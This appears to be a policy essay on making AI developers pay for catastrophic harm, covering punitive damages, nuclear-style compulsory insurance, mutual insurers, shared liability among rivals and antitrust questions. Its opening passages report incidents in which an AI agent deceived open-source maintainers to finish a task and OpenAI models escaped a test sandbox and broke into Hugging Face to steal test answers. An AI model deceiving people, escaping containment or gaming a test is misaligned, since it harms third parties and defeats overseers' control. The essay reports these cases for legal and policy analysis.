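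This looks a lot like the clinical trial, since in both cases a system deceived people to finish a task, and nobody had told it to deceive them. But nothing would be owed under Weil's formula, because a claimant with no losses gets no share of the punitive damages. Hanson's might require a payment if a court counted the maintainer's wasted time as harm. The case has three of Hanson's signs, since the system was an agent, could do a wide range of tasks and deceived people intentionally. Negligent monitoring might be a fourth, since nobody at AISI was watching the runs live. With *M* at $1 million and *F* at 2, the bill would be about $8 million for three signs or $16 million for four. AISI might have to pay it, since it chose the settings, and Weil doubts that lawsuits do much to change how governments behave.

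AISI says the agents came close to succeeding in several cases, and that the outcome depended on human vigilance. Success would have put malicious code in one open-source project, which could have been expensive but far less harmful than a million deaths. The agents did not try to break out of their test environment or attack AISI's own systems. The incident is better evidence that Mythos 5 would deceive people to reach a goal than that a catastrophe nearly happened in July.

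It also shows how hard it would be to weight a case by its connection to a catastrophe. AISI's remedies include tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring of tests. Those would probably have stopped this accident cheaply, but limits on one testing environment would do little to make the same model safer elsewhere. Training the model not to deceive people would reduce both dangers, and the differences between models in Anthropic's replays suggest that some training methods work much better than others. A court would set *e* close to zero if it had AISI's remedies in mind, but might set it close to one if it had training in mind.

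The attack on Hugging Face is a better test of Weil's scheme because it had a real victim. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards when the models escaped from an isolated environment through an unknown software flaw. They then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. Weil notes that the defendant has identified itself and can afford to pay, and he thinks courts should consider punitive damages in cases like this. He accepts that the uninsurable risk may have been small, since the models' only goal seems to have been to get the answers. But he argues that once they had escaped, only the narrowness of that goal prevented worse harm.

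The size of the punitive damages depends almost entirely on the jury's estimate of the risk. If the test carried a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction, they would total $80 million. At one in a million they would total $80 billion, and a jury could not tell from evidence of the attack itself which estimate was closer to the truth. Such a case may never reach a jury. The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* reports that the head of Hugging Face wanted a way to hold companies accountable for such mistakes, but said his company would not sue for now.

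Other cases look more like honest confusion. Anthropic found four incidents in its own cybersecurity tests in which Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. An attack on a real website reveals much less about a model's goals if its testers told it the website was fake than if it continues after learning the website is real.

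Several of these incidents came to light within a few weeks, which gives some support to Weil's hope that dangerous systems will be noticed early. We can't tell from them how many such accidents to expect for each catastrophe, but they may make recklessness easier to prove. The law professor Ryan Calo told The Straits Times that OpenAI could point to the lack of precedent if someone sued it, but that later defendants could not. A developer that now runs a similar test with the safeguards off and nobody watching will find it much harder to claim that it could not have known.

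## Compulsory insurance on the model of nuclear power

Suing after an accident works only if the defendant can pay. The United States has tried to guarantee this for nuclear power since 1957, when Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. Private companies had been reluctant to build reactors because one bad accident could cost more than any of them owned. Tran (2026) explains in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that insurers were just as wary, and that the government did not want to take on unlimited liability for the sake of private profits. The Act makes reactor owners buy insurance and help pay for one another's accidents, and in return it caps what they can owe. Tran cites a 2025 call by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to make AI companies buy insurance of this kind.

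### How the Act pays for an accident

The money would come in layers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses US reactors, and the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the current amounts:

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | The site's private insurer | $500 million |
| Second | The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme, after the accident | Up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total |
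| Surcharge | The same owners, if a court finds that claims may exceed the first two layers | Up to about $7.9 million more per reactor, or $750 million in total |
| Beyond the cap | Congress decides whether to provide more | Not fixed |

For an accident at one reactor, the cap is therefore about $16.3 billion.

Suppose an accident does $5 billion of harm to the public. The site's insurance pays the first $500 million, and the 95 reactors share the other $4.5 billion equally, at about $47 million each. The owner of the damaged reactor loses the reactor, but otherwise pays the same $47 million as an owner whose reactor has never had a problem. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) notes that the law limits these payments to $24.7 million per reactor per year, so collecting $47 million from each would take two years. Collecting the maximum from each would take more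 than six.

The second layer is only a promise to pay, which a bankrupt owner might not keep. *Nuclear Regulation*, a report by the US Government Accountability Office, examined one version of this problem by reviewing the insurance rules for plants owned by limited liability companies, whose parent companies would not normally have to pay their debts.

The Act also makes suing simpler. A reactor's owner must accept all liability for nuclear harm to the public, so victims don't have to work out whether a supplier was at fault. After a severe release of radiation, the owner must give up most of its legal defences, which comes close to strict liability. All other property and liability insurance in the United States excludes nuclear accidents.

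The biggest test so far came in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Insurers had $140 million available at the time. They advanced living expenses to families who had evacuated and reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. They later settled a class action over residents' economic losses. By the time the last lawsuit ended in 2003, they had paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

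That was about half of what they had available. Three Mile Island is good evidence that the system can pay quickly after a moderate accident. But no US accident has reached the second layer, so collecting $15 billion from the owners of 95 reactors is untested.

### The nuclear insurers and what they inspect

American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), an association of ordinary insurance companies, sells the $500 million policies and administers the second layer. In 2025, a site with one reactor paid an average premium of about $1.1 million, or 0.22% of the cover it bought. According to ANI's *Insurance*, the $500 million is a lifetime limit for each site, so each claim paid leaves less for later ones.

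American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) says in *Engineering* that its inspectors examine reactors, unusual events, planned modifications, emergency preparations and the transport of radioactive material, among other things. They use their findings to set premiums and to recommend ways to make losses rarer or smaller. Trout reports that each plant's premium depends partly on an engineering score from these inspections. ANI's inspections are meant to supplement the NRC's.

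A second insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), covers damage to the plants themselves. It is a mutual, owned by the companies it insures. Wikipedia's *Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited* traces its founding in 1980 to the Three Mile Island accident. The NRC worried afterward that owners might be unable to afford a clean-up, so it began to require at least $1.06 billion of property insurance at each site. NEIL is the only company that currently sells this insurance.

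NEIL uses its own panel of nuclear engineers to help members prevent losses. If it runs short of money, it can demand ten times each member's annual premium. It requires members to have a good credit rating or put up collateral so that they could pay. The rating agency AM Best reports that NEIL has never had to make such a demand.

NEIL's members must also join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), through which the industry inspects its own plants and shares good practice. Trout describes a utility that ignored INPO's warnings. INPO took the unusual step of showing the warnings to the utility's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. The prospect of losing their jobs is probably a stronger threat to executives than a higher premium, since even doubling the average premium would cost a single-reactor site only another $1.1 million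 a year.

### Whether the cap is a subsidy

Reactor owners do not pay to insure losses above the cap, so critics call the cap a subsidy. The Congressional Research Service compares the cap with the damage from the 2011 disaster at Fukushima in Japan, where three reactors released radiation and caused, according to media accounts, more than $90 billion of damage to the public. Liability for a similar accident at three US reactors would be capped at $47.8 billion, because owners would contribute to the second layer once for each damaged reactor. Victims would bear at least $42 billion of the losses unless Congress paid, and the Act does not specify a source for that money.

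The size of the subsidy depends mostly on how likely such an accident is. If a site had a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an accident like Fukushima, the missing $42 billion would be worth about $420,000 a year. If the chance were 1 in 1,000, it would be worth $42 million a year.

Published estimates of the subsidy differ almost as widely. In *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit* (1990), the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at $60 million a year per reactor before 1982, and at $22 million after Congress amended the Act in 1988. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes reworked the calculation in 1998 and reduced the second figure to about $2.3 million. In 2008, the Congressional Budget Office put the subsidy at about $600,000.

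Supporters of the Act reply that it gives victims a secure source of money, which ordinary lawsuits might not provide as quickly, or at all. This is a strong point, because Shavell's utility, with $100 million in assets, could pay only that much towards a $16 billion loss, whatever a court ordered. Victims can therefore be much better off under the Act even though reactor owners pay less than the full cost of their risk. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) think AI developers can learn from the nuclear system, but they point out that capping liability does not limit the harm itself.

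The Act is also much more lenient towards small reactors. A reactor below 100 megawatts needs at most $74 million of insurance and contributes nothing to the second layer. NuScale has designed a plant with up to six 77-megawatt reactors, for a total of 462 megawatts. A single policy of up to $74 million could cover all of them. The government would pay for further harm, up to a total of $560 million.

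### Trout's version for AI

In 2024, Trout proposed copying much of this system for developers of the most advanced AI. It would apply to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophic loss or easily could have. Lawmakers might define these events by the size of the loss, the kind of technical failure, the involvement of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear hazards, or damage to critical infrastructure.

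OpenAI would be strictly liable for the attack on Hugging Face if the definition covered any escape from an isolated test environment. But if the definition covered only losses above $1 billion, the new rule would not apply and Hugging Face would have to rely on ordinary tort law.

Liability would be strict, as under Trout's government scheme, but developers would keep a defence against victims who wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit it. Trout later added another reason for strict liability. Under negligence, courts tend to compare a defendant with the rest of its industry, so a single insurer covering every developer could save money by keeping the whole industry's standards low. Insurers can also save money by helping customers avoid blame instead of preventing accidents. Strict liability makes both tactics less useful.

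Only the developer would be liable, just as only the owner is liable for a reactor. Otherwise, one accident could lead to claims against the developer, its cloud provider and dozens of businesses that used the model, and one insurer might have sold policies to many of them. If all the liability falls on the developer, insurers can commit more money to its policy without worrying that the same accident will lead to claims on other policies they have sold.

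Trout would cap the developer's liability because he expects premiums to be prohibitive without a limit. He thinks a legal cap well above a developer's assets, combined with compulsory insurance, would be better than the present situation. He doubts that raising the cap much beyond $200 billion would make developers more careful, and thinks it would only make them do less.

Doing less would sometimes be the right result. The earlier developer can spend $1 billion to halve a 1% chance of a $5 trillion loss. If it faced $200 billion of liability, the precaution would save it $1 billion in expectation, just enough to cover the cost. But its remaining expected liability would be only $1 billion, while the expected harm to society would be $25 billion. The developer would take roughly the right precaution but still be far too willing to build the system. Trout's separate government fee would have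 to make up the difference.

Trout gives reasons besides the judgment-proof problem for making the insurance compulsory. The most successful developers may be the ones that most underestimate the danger, and a premium makes them pay now for a loss they do not expect. And if insurance were voluntary, the riskiest developers might be the most eager to buy it, which would raise the price for everyone else.

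Congress capped nuclear liability partly to persuade companies to build reactors. AI developers are already building without a cap, so lawmakers could ask for more in return for one. Kierans and colleagues suggest that a cap could encourage developers to adopt rigorous safety standards, with a federal body certifying that they had done so.

### A narrow mandate without captives

By December 2025, Trout had concluded that a badly designed insurance requirement would achieve very little. He compares two versions:

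| | Broad mandate | Narrow mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that use their models | A few developers of the most advanced models |
| Harm covered | Many kinds, including small and frequent accidents | Specific catastrophic risks |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may add many | Insurers may not exclude infrastructure failures or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm |
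| Who may sell it | Almost any insurer, including captives | Insurers with a high financial rating, but no pure captives |

Trout expects that under the broad mandate, several insurers would compete for customers by selling small policies cheaply. They would do little research beforehand and learn the size of the risk from claims. This can work for common accidents, but the first catastrophe may bankrupt an insurer that takes this approach. Insurers would therefore exclude catastrophes wherever the law allowed it.

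The narrow mandate is meant to make an insurer study these risks in advance. It has only a few customers, so it can examine each one closely, and each policy is large enough to justify the expense. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get disproportionate attention. The rating requirement is meant to stop developers from buying cheap cover from an insurer that could not pay.

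A pure captive is an insurer that insures only the company that owns it. Large companies often use captives to satisfy insurance requirements, and Trout expects Google and Microsoft to do so if the law allows it. But a captive brings in no outside judgement, so a company that was too optimistic about its model could also set its premium too low. If Google's captive underestimated a risk and lost $2 billion, Google would bear the loss just as it would without insurance. Trout adds that if the largest developers insured themselves, smaller ones might be unable to find cover.

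A ban on captives would need careful drafting, because companies sometimes pay an outside insurer to issue a policy and then have their captive take back the risk. If the law allowed this arrangement, known as fronting, the outside insurer would have little reason to inspect the company.

It is also unclear who would sell the insurance. From his conversations with insurers, Trout thinks a few might offer several hundred million dollars of cover for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, but that the market would probably fail well before $2 billion. At those rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, compared with $4.4 million at the rate for a single-reactor nuclear site.

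Trout proposes encouraging developers to form a mutual, and threatening to make insurance companies provide a joint pool if the developers do not. He cites American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) as a precedent for the threat. But ANI calls itself a voluntary association and dates its founding to 1956, a year before the Price-Anderson Act. The government may have put pressure on ANI's members, but ANI is weak evidence that lawmakers can force unwilling insurers to cover a new kind of catastrophe.

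The $2 billion limit is a bigger weakness. In 2024, Trout wanted a cap well above what developers could pay, but $2 billion is only 2% of what the $100 billion developer has. With the policy, the developer and its insurer could together pay 2.04% of a $5 trillion loss, up from the 2% the developer could pay alone. The policy would do more for the victims of a start-up worth $1 billion, because it would triple the money available to them. For the largest developers, nearly all the benefit would have to come from the insurer inspecting them and demanding precautions because it had $2 billion at stake.

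### How far AI resembles nuclear power

The nuclear system can spread the cost of an accident over 95 reactors, but Trout's mandate would apply to only a few AI developers. If five of them shared a second layer of $15 billion, each would owe up to $3 billion, 19 times the maximum for one reactor.

Deciding who should be liable is also harder for AI than for nuclear power. A reactor has a known operator, usually a large company. Tran imagines a firm in Southeast Asia that uses a freely available American model, such as Meta's Llama, to build a chatbot that gives medical advice. The firm may be too small to pay for serious harm, and Meta may not know the chatbot exists. Trout's rule would make developers like Meta liable for a catastrophe, and they at least have more money to pay for the damage. The rule is less fair if the smaller firm had removed the model's safeguards.

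A reactor accident also starts in a known place, so after Three Mile Island, insurers could find the families who had left their homes nearby and pay their expenses. A flawed AI model could hurt people in dozens of countries on the same day, and those people would have different laws and very different access to insurance.

Even the nuclear industry has struggled with harm that crosses borders. Two international systems, the Paris and Vienna Conventions, operated separately until the late 1980s, so an accident in a country under one did not automatically create liability to victims in a country under the other. China belongs to neither. The United States later joined a third agreement, which adds only about $57 million to the $16 billion available for a US accident. Tran expects an agreement on AI to be even harder to reach, because the United States and China are competing and each has reasons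 to let other countries bear some of the risk.

Nuclear rules can also change slowly because reactors change slowly. In March 2026, the NRC issued what *NRC approves new regulatory pathway for next-generation reactors* (Marshall and Camacho, 2026) describes as the first rewrite of its licensing rules in three decades. But because of new reactor designs, the NRC had advised Congress to extend the Act for only 10 years instead of the usual 20, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021). Congress extended it for 40 years. An insurer can inspect the same reactor for decades, but AI developers may replace a model within months, and an inspection of the old model may reveal little about the new one.

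Nuclear power and AI differ most in their worst cases. The Fukushima accident's $90 billion cost is less than six times the US liability cap for an accident at one reactor. The $10 trillion loss from an AI system that killed a million people would be more than 600 times that cap. Trout intends his insurance mandate only for catastrophes that insurers could pay for.

Nobody can run a commercial reactor in the United States without a licence from the NRC. Trout thinks INPO's control over its members worked partly because the government was always ready to step in. Kierans and colleagues note that developers and contracted evaluators are largely responsible for checking whether advanced AI systems are safe. They also warn against relying on formal rules alone. Japan had nuclear safety procedures before Fukushima, but companies and officials could follow them while overlooking uncomfortable facts.

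Trout does not claim that insurance could replace regulation, and he takes seriously the worry that it might discourage governments from building their own expertise. ANI's engineers inspect plants that the NRC has already licensed and continues to inspect, so their record is weak evidence of how well an insurer could restrain AI developers if no public agency were doing the same job.

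## Making AI companies pay for one another's disasters

Small risks from several companies add up. If five AI developers each have a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and the chances are independent, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe in a given year is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. Over ten years it reaches 39.5%. A developer that considers only its own 1% may find it tolerable, but the public faces the combined risk. Owners of nuclear reactors already help pay for one another's accidents, and similar proposals for AI companies all need a way to decide how much each company owes.

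### Dividing the risk

If the risks are independent, each company can pay for its own 1%. Five such payments cover 5%, slightly more than the 4.9% chance of at least one catastrophe, because two companies might each cause one in the same year. For extinction, which can happen only once, the gap between the sum of the risks and the combined chance widens as the risks grow. Five independent 20% risks add up to 100%, but the combined chance of extinction is 67%.

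But developers affect one another's risks by copying one another's methods, so a single flaw could cause all five risks. The public's risk would then be closer to 1% than to 4.9%. It is unclear whether the company that invented the flawed method should pay for it or the companies that copied it, possibly without permission. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) mentions a report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had begun working together against Chinese actors who were replicating their work.

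A company can also make its rivals more dangerous by racing them, or it may add nothing to the danger because someone else would have built the same system anyway. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Ben Gil Friedman, 2025) quotes Elon Musk, who held back on AI and humanoid robots until he decided that "it's happening whether I do it or not".

Suppose company A has three-quarters of the industry's computing power and a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion loss, while company B has the other quarter and a 3% chance of causing the same loss. Together they create about $40 billion of expected harm. A government could charge each company by its size, by the measured risk of its systems, or by its marginal contribution, meaning how much lower the total risk would be without it.

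A company's marginal contribution depends on how the companies affect each other. Suppose A and B are racing, and B would create only a 1% risk without A, and A only 0.5% without B. Suppose instead that each would replace the other, so that B alone would take over A's customers and create the whole 4% risk, while A alone would create 1.5%.

| Basis of the charge | A pays | B pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
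| Size | $30 billion | $10 billion | $40 billion |
| Measured risk | $10 billion | $30 billion | $40 billion |
| Marginal contribution, no effect on each other | $10 billion | $30 billion | $40 billion |
| Marginal contribution, racing | $30 billion | $35 billion | $65 billion |
| Marginal contribution, replacing each other | Nothing | $25 billion | $25 billion |

Size is the easiest of these to check, but charging by size makes B pay the least even though it creates most of the risk, and neither company can lower its bill by being careful. Charging by measured risk fixes both problems but ignores how each company pushes the other to hurry. Charging by marginal contribution includes that effect. In the race, it makes each company pay exactly what the public would save if that company left, which is right for deterrence but collects far more in total than the expected harm.

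If the companies would replace each other, A pays nothing, although its systems are as dangerous as before. Musk's argument would get him a discount, and all his rivals could make it too. In a similar problem in tort law, two people each start a fire, and the fires merge and burn down a house that either fire would have destroyed alone. Courts generally hold both people liable.

The Shapley value, a compromise from game theory, averages what a company adds when it is alone and what it adds when it joins the other. In the race, A would pay $17.5 billion and B $22.5 billion, for a total of exactly $40 billion. But calculating these shares requires knowing how each company would have behaved without its rival. Testers can examine existing systems, so measured risk is probably the best basis in practice.

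### Shared residual liability

Friedman, a law student at the University of Pennsylvania (not the economist David Friedman), proposes a rule he calls shared residual liability. If an AI company causes a catastrophe and cannot pay for all of it, the other frontier AI companies must pay the rest. He models this on state insurance guaranty funds. When an American insurer becomes insolvent, the other insurers in the state contribute to a fund that pays its customers' claims.

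Courts would decide who was liable for the disaster under whatever liability law applied, and the rule would cover only what the liable company could not pay. Friedman accepts that the rule would achieve little if courts rarely held developers liable.

Each company's share would depend on how risky it was. Friedman suggests a formula that uses computing power, the number of parameters in a company's models (the adjustable values set during training) and revenue from AI products. He compares it to the formulas used to set banks' contributions to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits. The aim is to reward companies for becoming safer, but all three inputs mainly measure size. A company that halved its risk without shrinking would owe the same share, so the formula would also have to include safety test results.

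Friedman's simplest trigger is an exhaustion threshold, under which the other companies pay nothing until the responsible company has paid everything it can. He worries that this might destroy a company that was close to a major safety breakthrough, or hand its staff and technology to a less scrupulous buyer. The law could instead make the others pay once damages passed a fixed sum or a set percentage of what the responsible company could pay. It could also let an official decide when the others pay, or keep the exhaustion threshold and allow exceptions. Exceptions would be hard to administer fairly, because any company facing bankruptcy could claim its research was too important to lose.

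### A $2 trillion disaster

Suppose one of five companies causes $2 trillion of damage and can pay only $400 billion. Paying that bankrupts it and leaves $1.6 trillion for the other four to cover. Each of them can also pay up to $400 billion, and the formula gives them shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%.

| Company | Share | Bill | Pays | Has left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest rival | 40% | $640 billion | $400 billion | Nothing |
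| Second rival | 30% | $480 billion | $400 billion | Nothing |
| Third rival | 20% | $320 billion | $320 billion | $80 billion |
| Safest rival | 10% | $160 billion | $160 billion | $240 billion |

The two riskiest rivals also go bankrupt, and the victims are still $320 billion short. The two surviving companies have exactly $320 billion left between them. If the law makes them pay a second time to cover the shortfall, the victims receive the full $2 trillion, but all five companies are bankrupt.

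The riskiest rival fails once total damage passes $1.4 trillion, because its 40% share then exceeds $400 billion. In a smaller disaster, victims receive full compensation and only the responsible company fails. Equal shares would raise that limit to $2 trillion but would not reward companies for being careful.

No formula can raise more than the $2 trillion the five companies have. That would cover 40% of the $5 trillion loss in the earlier example, or 20% of the $10 trillion loss from a million deaths. The companies might also have much less after a disaster. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), which proposes catastrophe bonds for AI, points out that a serious AI disaster would probably sharply reduce the value of AI companies. If the four rivals could pay only half as much, the victims would receive at most $1.2 trillion.

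### Rivals as watchdogs

With an exhaustion threshold, the responsible company loses its $400 billion whether or not the others have to pay the rest, so the rule gives it no new reason of its own to take care. The rule works by giving the other companies a reason to interfere, as the title of Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* suggests.

Suppose the company has a 1% chance of causing this disaster and could halve that chance for $5 billion. The precaution is worth $10 billion to society but only $2 billion to the company, so it refuses. If the law allows rivals to be billed too, each of them also stands to lose $400 billion, so the precaution is worth $2 billion to each. Any two rivals would gain by paying the remaining $3 billion between them, although each would prefer that others pay it.

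Friedman expects companies to agree on safety practices and outside audits, and to share tools that detect or restrain dangerous behaviour in AI systems. At present a company has little reason to develop such tools for others, because rivals can copy them without paying. If it has to help pay for its rivals' disasters, it gains when they use its tools. Friedman also thinks companies could respond faster than regulators because they know more about the technology.

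Some of this cooperation has begun without any such rule. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* says the three companies had been talking for weeks by September 2026 and were reportedly planning an industry standards body. But a reckless company could ignore such a body, and its rivals have no right to inspect its systems or stop its training runs. They could offer to pay for its precautions, but that would reward it for being dangerous. State regulators license the insurers in a guaranty fund and examine their finances, so those insurers do not have to rely on one another's vigilance.

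### An insurer owned by the AI companies

A mutual insurer would give the companies a more formal way to supervise one another. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) describes a non-profit mutual whose premiums would depend on each member's activity and risk. Unlike Friedman's rule, it would collect money before a disaster, and it could require inspections and precautions as a condition of coverage.

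Trout compares insuring AI developers together to insuring a whole street against fire. A fireproof house also protects the houses next door, but its owner isn't paid for that. An insurer that covers the whole street has more reason to pay for fire prevention, because it saves money on every house. Likewise, an insurer that covered every leading AI developer would benefit from safety research that any of them could use.

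Trout finds that the best-known cases of insurers making an industry safer nearly all involve mutuals, partly because members know the business and put pressure on one another. Rival shipowners have insured one another through mutual clubs for about 170 years, and the clubs now cover more than 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage. Many of the largest American law firms have formed mutuals too. But an AI mutual might have to judge its members for years without seeing a catastrophe, whereas a shipping club can learn from frequent accidents.

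Trout relies on no single member controlling the mutual's board. That would help against one reckless member, but all the members would want low premiums, and a majority might want weak standards. His requirement that the insurer have a high financial rating would limit underpricing. Independent directors would help too, especially if the mutual borrowed engineers from its members, as Trout suggests. Those engineers would understand the systems, but they might hesitate to criticise a company they expected to return to.

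If the companies formed no mutual, Trout would fall back on his compulsory pool of insurance companies, called a joint-underwriting company. He ranks it second because it would probably invest less in preventing losses. He also expects it to charge higher premiums and have a more hostile relationship with developers. Its one clear advantage is that the people setting the standards would not work for the companies that had to meet them. Its main disadvantage is that insurers would have to risk their own money on a danger they did not create.

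Neither insurer would replace Friedman's rule, because Trout's $2 billion policy would add almost nothing to the money available for a $2 trillion disaster. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* treats a mutual as one of several ways to handle catastrophic AI risk, alongside special liability rules and government support.

### Careful companies and reckless ones

A careful company could lose far more from its rivals' accidents than from its own. Suppose a disaster like the $2 trillion example would cost every company $400 billion, and the careful company has a 0.1% chance per year of causing one, while each of its four rivals has a 1% chance. The careful company's expected loss is then $0.4 billion a year from its own risk and about $16 billion from its rivals', so it might reasonably decide to leave the industry to them.

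Friedman would charge safer companies a smaller share, but that does not help them in a disaster large enough to bankrupt every company. A cap would help more. If no company had to pay more than $100 billion for a rival's disaster, the careful company's expected bill would fall from $16 billion to $4 billion. But the victims would then receive only $800 billion of their $2 trillion in losses. Someone innocent bears the loss either way, and the victims had even less influence over the reckless company than its rivals did.

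Sharing the cost could also make each company less careful about its own systems. Only an exhaustion threshold avoids this. If the others started paying after the responsible company had paid $100 billion, halving its 1% risk of a disaster would save it an expected $0.5 billion instead of $2 billion. Friedman suggests treating the others' money as a loan that the responsible company must repay, and restricting that company's access to government grants.

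AI Frontiers sees the same problem in bonds that pay out when losses across the whole industry pass a certain level. It proposes tying each developer's payments to an independent index of that developer's safety practices. The same index could set the shares under Friedman's rule, which would deal with his formula's bias towards size. Trout thinks the worst arrangement is a national fund like the one for American oil spills, which gets most of its money from a fixed tax per barrel that careful and careless oil companies pay at the same rate.

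### Safety agreements and cartels

Companies that pay for one another's disasters have good reason to discuss their models, tests and release dates. Antitrust law restricts such discussions between competitors, because an agreement to release products more slowly can also protect profits.

The conflict reached the courts in September 2026. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* recounts how Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down until safety research caught up, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX joined him the same day. Six days later, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to improve their products more slowly. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. Amodei had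 said that some safety talks would need an antitrust waiver, and the plaintiffs use this as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk.

Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably survive the "rule of reason", under which courts weigh an agreement's effects on competition, but he would add an explicit exemption to remove any doubt. He is probably right about shared tools and audits. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites a 2014 statement by federal agencies that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

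Agreements about the pace of development are much less secure under antitrust law. One expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) argued that a Supreme Court case about professional engineers may stop courts from accepting safety, or any other such goal, as a justification for an agreement that harms competition.

An exemption also has little support. Most of the experts the Chamber asked preferred guidance from the antitrust agencies. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an exemption a ruse. Mondaq reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Guidance would reassure companies about the agencies' intentions, but it could not stop private lawsuits like the one in September.

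A mutual might avoid some of these problems. Trout notes that the McCarran-Ferguson Act shields insurers from much of federal antitrust law. A mutual's inspectors could also examine each member's secrets without revealing them to the others. They could require a safety test while letting each company choose its own release dates. But the Act might not protect a mutual that told all its members to train new models more slowly.

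### Companies outside the scheme

Ferguson's "moat" would keep out smaller competitors. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some lawmakers and smaller technology companies fear a waiver would strengthen the largest developers. Shared liability could have the same effect even without a waiver. A rival's disaster would bankrupt a start-up worth $1 billion if the start-up owed 0.1% of the $1.6 trillion bill, which is $1.6 billion.

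Trout would require only the few most advanced developers to carry insurance. If the law included smaller ones, it could scale the cover they needed to their activity. The McCarran-Ferguson Act does not protect boycotts, so a mutual could not arbitrarily refuse a new member. But the newcomer's competitors would own the mutual and could still set a premium the newcomer could not afford, so an insurance regulator would need the power to review the mutual's prices.

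Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are a harder case. Their developers cannot recall a dangerous model or see everyone who uses it, so a mutual might have good reason to charge them more. But its other members would also profit if high premiums drove out a free competitor. A fair premium would reflect only the danger that the release added to what people could already download. This is again a marginal contribution, and just as difficult to estimate.

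Foreign developers might pay nothing, even if their systems hurt Americans. A government can put pressure on some of them through their customers. The United States, for example, could forbid American businesses to buy AI services from an uninsured company. It already requires foreign oil tankers to show that they could pay for a spill before they use its ports. A ban on buying from uninsured companies would not affect a developer with no American customers, or stop someone from downloading its models.

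Even so, a national scheme could reduce the total risk. Suppose it halved the yearly risk from each of five American companies to 0.5%, while two foreign companies stayed at 1%. The total yearly risk would fall from 6.8% to 4.4%. The foreign companies might take more risks as they won customers from their slower American rivals, but the scheme would increase the total risk only if the risk from each foreign company rose above about 2.2%.

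## How far developers should be liable

A rule that makes AI companies cover one another's unpaid damages does nothing until a court holds one of them liable, and lawyers disagree about when a court should. The choice between strict liability and negligence matters most for accidents that a developer could pay for. Suppose a developer with $100 billion in assets has an AI system with a 1% chance of killing 1,000 people. At $10 million per life, the loss would be $10 billion, a tenth of the developer's assets, and the expected harm is $100 million. A $20 million precaution that halves the chance would therefore reduce expected harm by $50 million. A strictly liable developer would buy it to save that amount in expected damages, and a developer liable only for negligence would buy it too, as long as a court would consider it careless not to.

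### The case for strict liability

The two rules give different results if nobody has invented the precaution yet. Suppose the developer would have to spend the $20 million on research to find it. No court would blame a company for lacking a safeguard that doesn't exist, so under negligence the research saves the developer nothing. Under strict liability, successful research saves it $50 million. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) gives this as a reason to prefer strict liability. He adds that strict liability is easier to apply, because a jury doesn't have to decide what a careful developer would have done.

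American courts already apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and remain risky even when people take care. Weil's examples are blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. Ramakrishnan points out that courts have generally refused to apply this rule to people who sell dangerous things, such as guns, rather than use them. Developing dangerous models may also soon be too common to count as abnormally dangerous.

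A legislature could simply declare AI development abnormally dangerous. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill that the non-profit wrote for US states in July 2026, would do this. It applies to developers that have used more than about 10^26 calculations in a training run, and would make them strictly liable for harm that reaches any of four thresholds:

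- 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to 500 people
- more than $1 billion of property damage
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure

Deaths, injuries and property damage can come from one event or build up over twelve months. Unexpected behaviour by the model is no defence.

Liability would be joint and several, so victims could collect the full sum from any frontier developer that helped to build the model. Suppose one frontier developer trains a model, a second improves it, and the improved model does $10 billion of harm. If the second can pay only $1 billion, the victims could collect the other $9 billion from the first. Businesses that only use or adapt the model would owe nothing under the bill, though victims could still sue them under existing law. Developers could not shift their liability to these businesses by contract.

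A developer that releases a model's weights would be strictly liable for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe the model causes within five years of the release, even if someone else's modified version caused it. The time limit makes some sense, because a five-year-old model will probably add little to what people can already download.

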